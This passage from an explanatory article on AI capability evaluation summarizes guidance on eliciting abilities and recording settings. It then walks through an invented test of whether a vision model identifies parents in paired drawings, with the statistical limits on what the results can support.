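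The International Network, whose members include the US, the UK and the EU, gives more detailed advice that builds on the January draft. It defines elicitation as bringing out abilities to the level relevant to the evaluator's goal, which isn't always the maximum. As a starting point, it advises evaluators to set aside two to five items for exploring, use 70% to 80% for choosing prompts and settings, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. It also advises them to record every setting they tried, which ones they discarded and why, and the model version, provider and reasoning effort.

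This guidance doesn't settle the dispute over the two scores, because it doesn't cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. How often a model mentions a relationship unasked is arguably a propensity, so the spontaneous score may fall outside the guidance altogether.

### An invented example from start to finish

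In this invented example, an evaluator wants to know how well Model A recognizes that an adult in a picture is a child's parent. She commissions 100 pairs of new drawings. Both drawings in a pair show the same adult and child, but one includes clues that the adult is the parent, such as family photographs on the wall, and the other includes clues that the adult is a teacher, a nurse or a neighbour. Three viewers agree on the relationship shown in every drawing.

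The basic open request is "Describe this image in detail," and the basic directed question is "How, if at all, are the people in this picture related to each other?" The evaluator fixes five wordings of each before seeing any results. Her stronger method puts worked examples before the directed question. She tries one, four and eight examples on 60 other drawings, finds that four work best, and runs that version once on the 200 drawings.

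This split keeps 77% of the drawings for the final scores, far more than the International Network's starting point. The Network says the number of items matters more than the percentages, and there is only one setting to tune.

A judge model labels whether each answer calls the adult the child's parent. The evaluator labels 100 answers to each kind of request by hand, and the judge's labels match hers on at least 97 of each 100.

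| Request | Parents identified, of 100 | Other adults called parents, of 100 | Drawings judged correctly | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, mean of five wordings (range) | 29 (24–34) | 4 (3–5) | 62.5% | 1.20 |
| Directed, mean of five wordings (range) | 71 (66–77) | 16 (14–18) | 77.5% | 1.55 |
| Directed, with four worked examples | 84 | 11 | 86.5% | 2.22 |

The gap between spontaneous and directed prompting is 42 points for parents identified. Resampling the pairs of drawings and the wordings together gives a range of 32 to 52 points for the middle 95% of the results.

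Her report gives the model version, the date, the provider, the sampling and reasoning settings, the limit on answer length and the full text of every prompt. It also mentions the versions with one and eight examples that she discarded. The numbers allow her to make these claims:

- When asked for a description in wordings like these, Model A identifies about 29% of the parents in such drawings and calls about 4% of the other adults parents.
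- When asked how the people are related, it identifies about 71% of the parents but also calls about 16% of the other adults parents.
- It uses the drawings to tell parents from other adults. Both drawings in a pair come with the same question, so the wording can't explain the difference between 71 and 16.
- With four worked examples it identifies 84% of the parents, with 11% false alarms, so the directed question alone did not bring out everything it could do.

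She can't claim that Model A understands family relationships, because she tested only one relationship in one style of drawing. She also can't report 77% as the directed score. It came from the best of five wordings, and reporting it would mean choosing the wording by its score on the test drawings.

The results are too weak to show that the directed question made Model A better at telling parents from other adults. Sensitivity rose from 1.20 to 1.55, but with 100 drawings of each kind, the difference of 0.35 has a standard error of about 0.33. Much of the rise in parents identified came from the model answering "parent" more readily. The evidence that the worked examples improved sensitivity is stronger, since it rose by a further 0.67, with a standard error of about 0.30.

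She also can't claim that Model A had already recognized those parents when it wrote its open descriptions, because it may have made the inference only after the question. Nor can she say that it mentions less unprompted than people do, because nobody gave people the same requests.

Model A never described nine of the 100 parents as parents, under any of the ten wordings or the stronger method. Chance alone could explain some of these failures, so they don't establish that the model cannot recognize the relationship in those nine drawings. If it had a 10% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts were independent, it would fail all 11 about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹ = 0.31).

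However many times a model fails with these prompts, it might still succeed with another method. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, an evaluator concludes that a model lacks an ability if no set of conditions works, but in practice no evaluator can try them all. For example, the family photographs in the nine drawings may be too small for the model to make out, and it might succeed with an enlarged crop.

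Failure can still be good evidence that a capability is absent. Firestone's example is Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers taught sign language because chimpanzees may have the wrong vocal tract for speech. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Because signing removed the most obvious obstacle, his failure was much better evidence than a chimpanzee's failure to speak would have been, though Firestone concedes that a more accommodating test might still succeed.

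The evaluator could strengthen her case in the same way, by enlarging the clues, asking about each one separately and checking that her methods reveal the ability in a model known to have it. Until then, she can report only that, with the methods she lists, Model A failed to identify the parent in nine drawings in 11 attempts at each.
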